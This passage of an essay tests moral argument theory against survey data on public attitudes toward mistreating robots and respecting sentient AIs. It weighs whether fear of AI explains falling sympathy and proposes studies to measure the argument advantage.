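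The prediction also fails in a case closer to robot abuse, that of parents who beat their children. The arguments favour condemning them by 0.28, yet acceptance rose slightly across the 35 countries with data. That doesn't contradict the long decline in approval in Sweden or New Zealand, but it shows that a good harm argument doesn't guarantee that acceptance will fall, even when the victim can obviously feel pain.

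Many of the 33 issues concern sex, marriage or abortion, so they are not 33 independent tests, and none concerns animals or machines. The correlation between opinion change and the advantage in loyalty, authority and purity arguments was −0.65, as strong as the main result but in the opposite direction. Strimling and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory, but it would also fit a simpler account in which societies have been moving away from religion and tradition for reasons unrelated to argument. The 2019 study gives some evidence against that account, because loyalty, authority and purity arguments explained little of the change in American opinion.

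Forecasting tests a theory better than explaining the past does. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published predictions for 2020 before the survey data came out, and the team later described them as accurate. But they compared their predictions with a forecast of no change since 2018, which was easier to beat than a forecast extending each issue's existing trend would have been. Strimling is an author of all these tests, so researchers who have no part in the theory need to check it.

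Jansson and Strimling tested the mechanism in an experiment with 375 Americans, using data from 2018. Participants rated their agreement with nine moral positions from −100 to 100. About a week later they rated them again, and two of the three groups first read a few sentences in favour of each position. The table shows the average change:

| | No arguments | Loyalty, authority and purity arguments | Care and fairness arguments |
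|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |

Care and fairness arguments shifted the views of both groups, while the other arguments shifted only conservatives' views, as the theory predicts. Compared with reading no arguments, these three effects were 0.44 to 0.54 standard deviations, which researchers usually call medium-sized. But those standard deviations are for each person's average over nine issues, which varies much less than answers to one question. On a typical question, a nine-point difference is only about 0.2 standard deviations, and less than 5% of the 200-point scale.

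Claims that reasoning changes moral opinion often rest on small effects. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) examines theories in which people reason their way to moral progress, and finds that the experiments cited for one leading theory moved judgements by less than a tenth of the scale. It concludes that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. Small shifts can add up over decades if they last and people keep hearing the same arguments, which partly defends moral argument theory. But Jansson and Strimling measured opinions immediately after people had read the arguments, which doesn't show whether the shifts last.

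### Which side has the advantage on robots?

Nobody appears to have measured the argument advantage for robot mistreatment, so what follows is inference. The harm argument against kicking a robot depends on a belief about the robot's mind that most Americans don't hold, while the liberty argument for letting owners do what they like with their property requires no such belief.

Suppose that people rate how well each kind of argument applies to an owner kicking his humanoid, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (very well):

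| | Harm | Fairness | Liberty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong", rated by people who think it can suffer | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "Acceptable", rated by the same people | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| "Wrong", rated by people who don't | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| "Acceptable", rated by the same people | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

With these invented ratings, "wrong" has an advantage of 0.30 among people who think the robot can suffer and −0.10 among the rest. If 17% of the public think it can suffer, the overall advantage is about −0.03, and the theory gives no useful prediction. If half the public came to think so, the overall advantage would be 0.10, still small.

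The theory's third assumption may also fail for robots. On most issues, people agree about which arguments apply because they agree about who could get hurt. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026), which reports twelve studies, traces political disagreement to different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to harm. With robots, people dispute whether there is a victim at all. A person can recognise "it suffers" as the other side's argument and be unmoved by it, so a survey could find that the argument applies without showing that it persuades.

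The mechanism also requires people to be discussing the question, as Strimling told Nautilus in *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg’s Climate Activism Effective?* In late 2024, 34% of Americans surveyed by Pauketat and colleagues said they had talked about robots or AI with a friend or relative, and presumably far fewer had talked about mistreating them.

The theory is easier to apply to the AIMS statements about *sentient* AIs, because these machines can suffer by definition. The harm argument should then favour protecting them, and sympathy should have grown slowly. Instead, the share of people who say that sentient AIs deserve respect has fallen by 11 points since 2021, which is faster than the rise in acceptance of homosexuality, the quickest change among the 33 international issues. The simplest application of the theory therefore predicts the wrong direction, and the speed of the fall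 suggests that people were reacting to events rather than gradually exchanging the same arguments.

### Does fear explain the fall in sympathy?

Fear of AI could reconcile the theory with the decline, because it gives opponents of robot rights their own arguments about harm. Someone who thinks that machines may hurt people has a reason to oppose legal rights for machines, since a machine with rights might be harder to switch off. Strimling and colleagues offer a similar explanation for immigrant rights, and both explanations share the weakness that they were proposed after the results were known.

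Pauketat and colleagues suggested a similar trade-off in their report on the 2023 AIMS wave, after perceived threat rose and support for protecting sentient AIs fell. In the 2023 supplement, people who felt more threatened and showed less concern were also less likely to trust AI, attribute a mind to it or support a bill of rights for sentient AIs. They warned that the data were only correlational and called for experiments.

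Those correlations have at least three possible explanations. Fear may reduce sympathy, people who feel little sympathy may be readier to see a threat, or a general dislike of AI may produce both. The last is plausible because people who trust AI and feel positively toward it also tend to express more moral concern.

Fear of AI grew over the same years that respect for it fell, which fits the threat explanation. The main rival explanation, that people came to doubt machines could feel, fits less well because belief that some current AIs are sentient barely changed.

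Other evidence counts against a simple trade-off between perceived threat and moral concern. Sentience Institute found that both rose between 2021 and 2023, so people can evidently become more worried about AI in general while caring more about particular machines. In 2024, Prolific participants felt less threatened than the national sample but also showed less concern, the opposite of what we would expect if threat were the main influence on sympathy.

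The decline is also so large that fear probably explains only part of it. Respect fell from 75% to 64%, while the share who think AI may harm future generations rose from 69% to 82%. If attitudes follow a bell curve and people agree with a statement once their attitude passes a fixed point, average respect fell by about 0.32 standard deviations and average fear rose by about 0.42. If each standard deviation of fear lowered respect by 0.3 standard deviations, fear would explain about 40% of the fall. Explaining all of it would take an effect of 0.75, which would be extraordinarily strong for two survey attitudes.

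Fear gives people a reason to deny machines rights or to keep the power to delete them, but kicking a harmless robot for fun makes nobody safer. Some YouTube commenters even cite possible revenge by robots as a reason to be kind to them. If fear drove the decline, support for legal rights should have fallen most and condemnation of torture least. Support for legal rights fell least among the four statements about sentient AIs with published figures for both 2021 and 2026, although chance could explain that. The 2026 answers on torture and physical damage would be a better test.

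Fear explains the growing support for bans more directly. Sentience Institute reports that people who perceive more risk are more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning sentient AI.

### How to measure the argument advantage

A researcher could measure the advantage using Strimling and colleagues' method, to compare robots with the 33 issues they studied. She would write ten questions, including whether it is wrong for an owner to kick his humanoid, insult it or delete its software. Some versions would state that the robot can feel pain. She would also ask about kicking one's own dog and smashing one's own car, for comparison.

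Each participant would answer yes or no and then rate how well each argument applies to each side. The standard list of arguments needs changes because "Someone suffers emotionally" assumes the robot is someone, and no item covers waste, danger from machines, or abusers moving on to people. The researcher should also calculate the advantage with and without arguments about violence, because a kick may count as violence even if the robot feels nothing.

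Participants should then say how convincing they find each argument and whether they think the robot can suffer. Vartanova and colleagues aimed for at least 40 ratings from each subgroup they compared. If 17% of people think the robot can suffer, 250 ratings per question would give about 42 from that group. Five hundred people rating five questions each would be enough. They should come from a national sample rather than Prolific.

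The researcher should publish her predictions before the next AIMS wave. An advantage of 0.3 or more for "wrong" would predict growing condemnation, while anything below 0.2 would mean the theory predicts little about attitudes toward robots.

A second experiment could test the effect of fear directly by having a random half of participants read a news report about the dangers of AI before they answer. It would need about 1,350 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in condemnation from 70% to 65%. If fear reduces condemnation by giving people arguments, those who read the report should find the harm arguments against protecting robots more convincing. If they condemn abuse less but don't find those arguments more convincing, fear must work in some other way, perhaps by making people like machines less.
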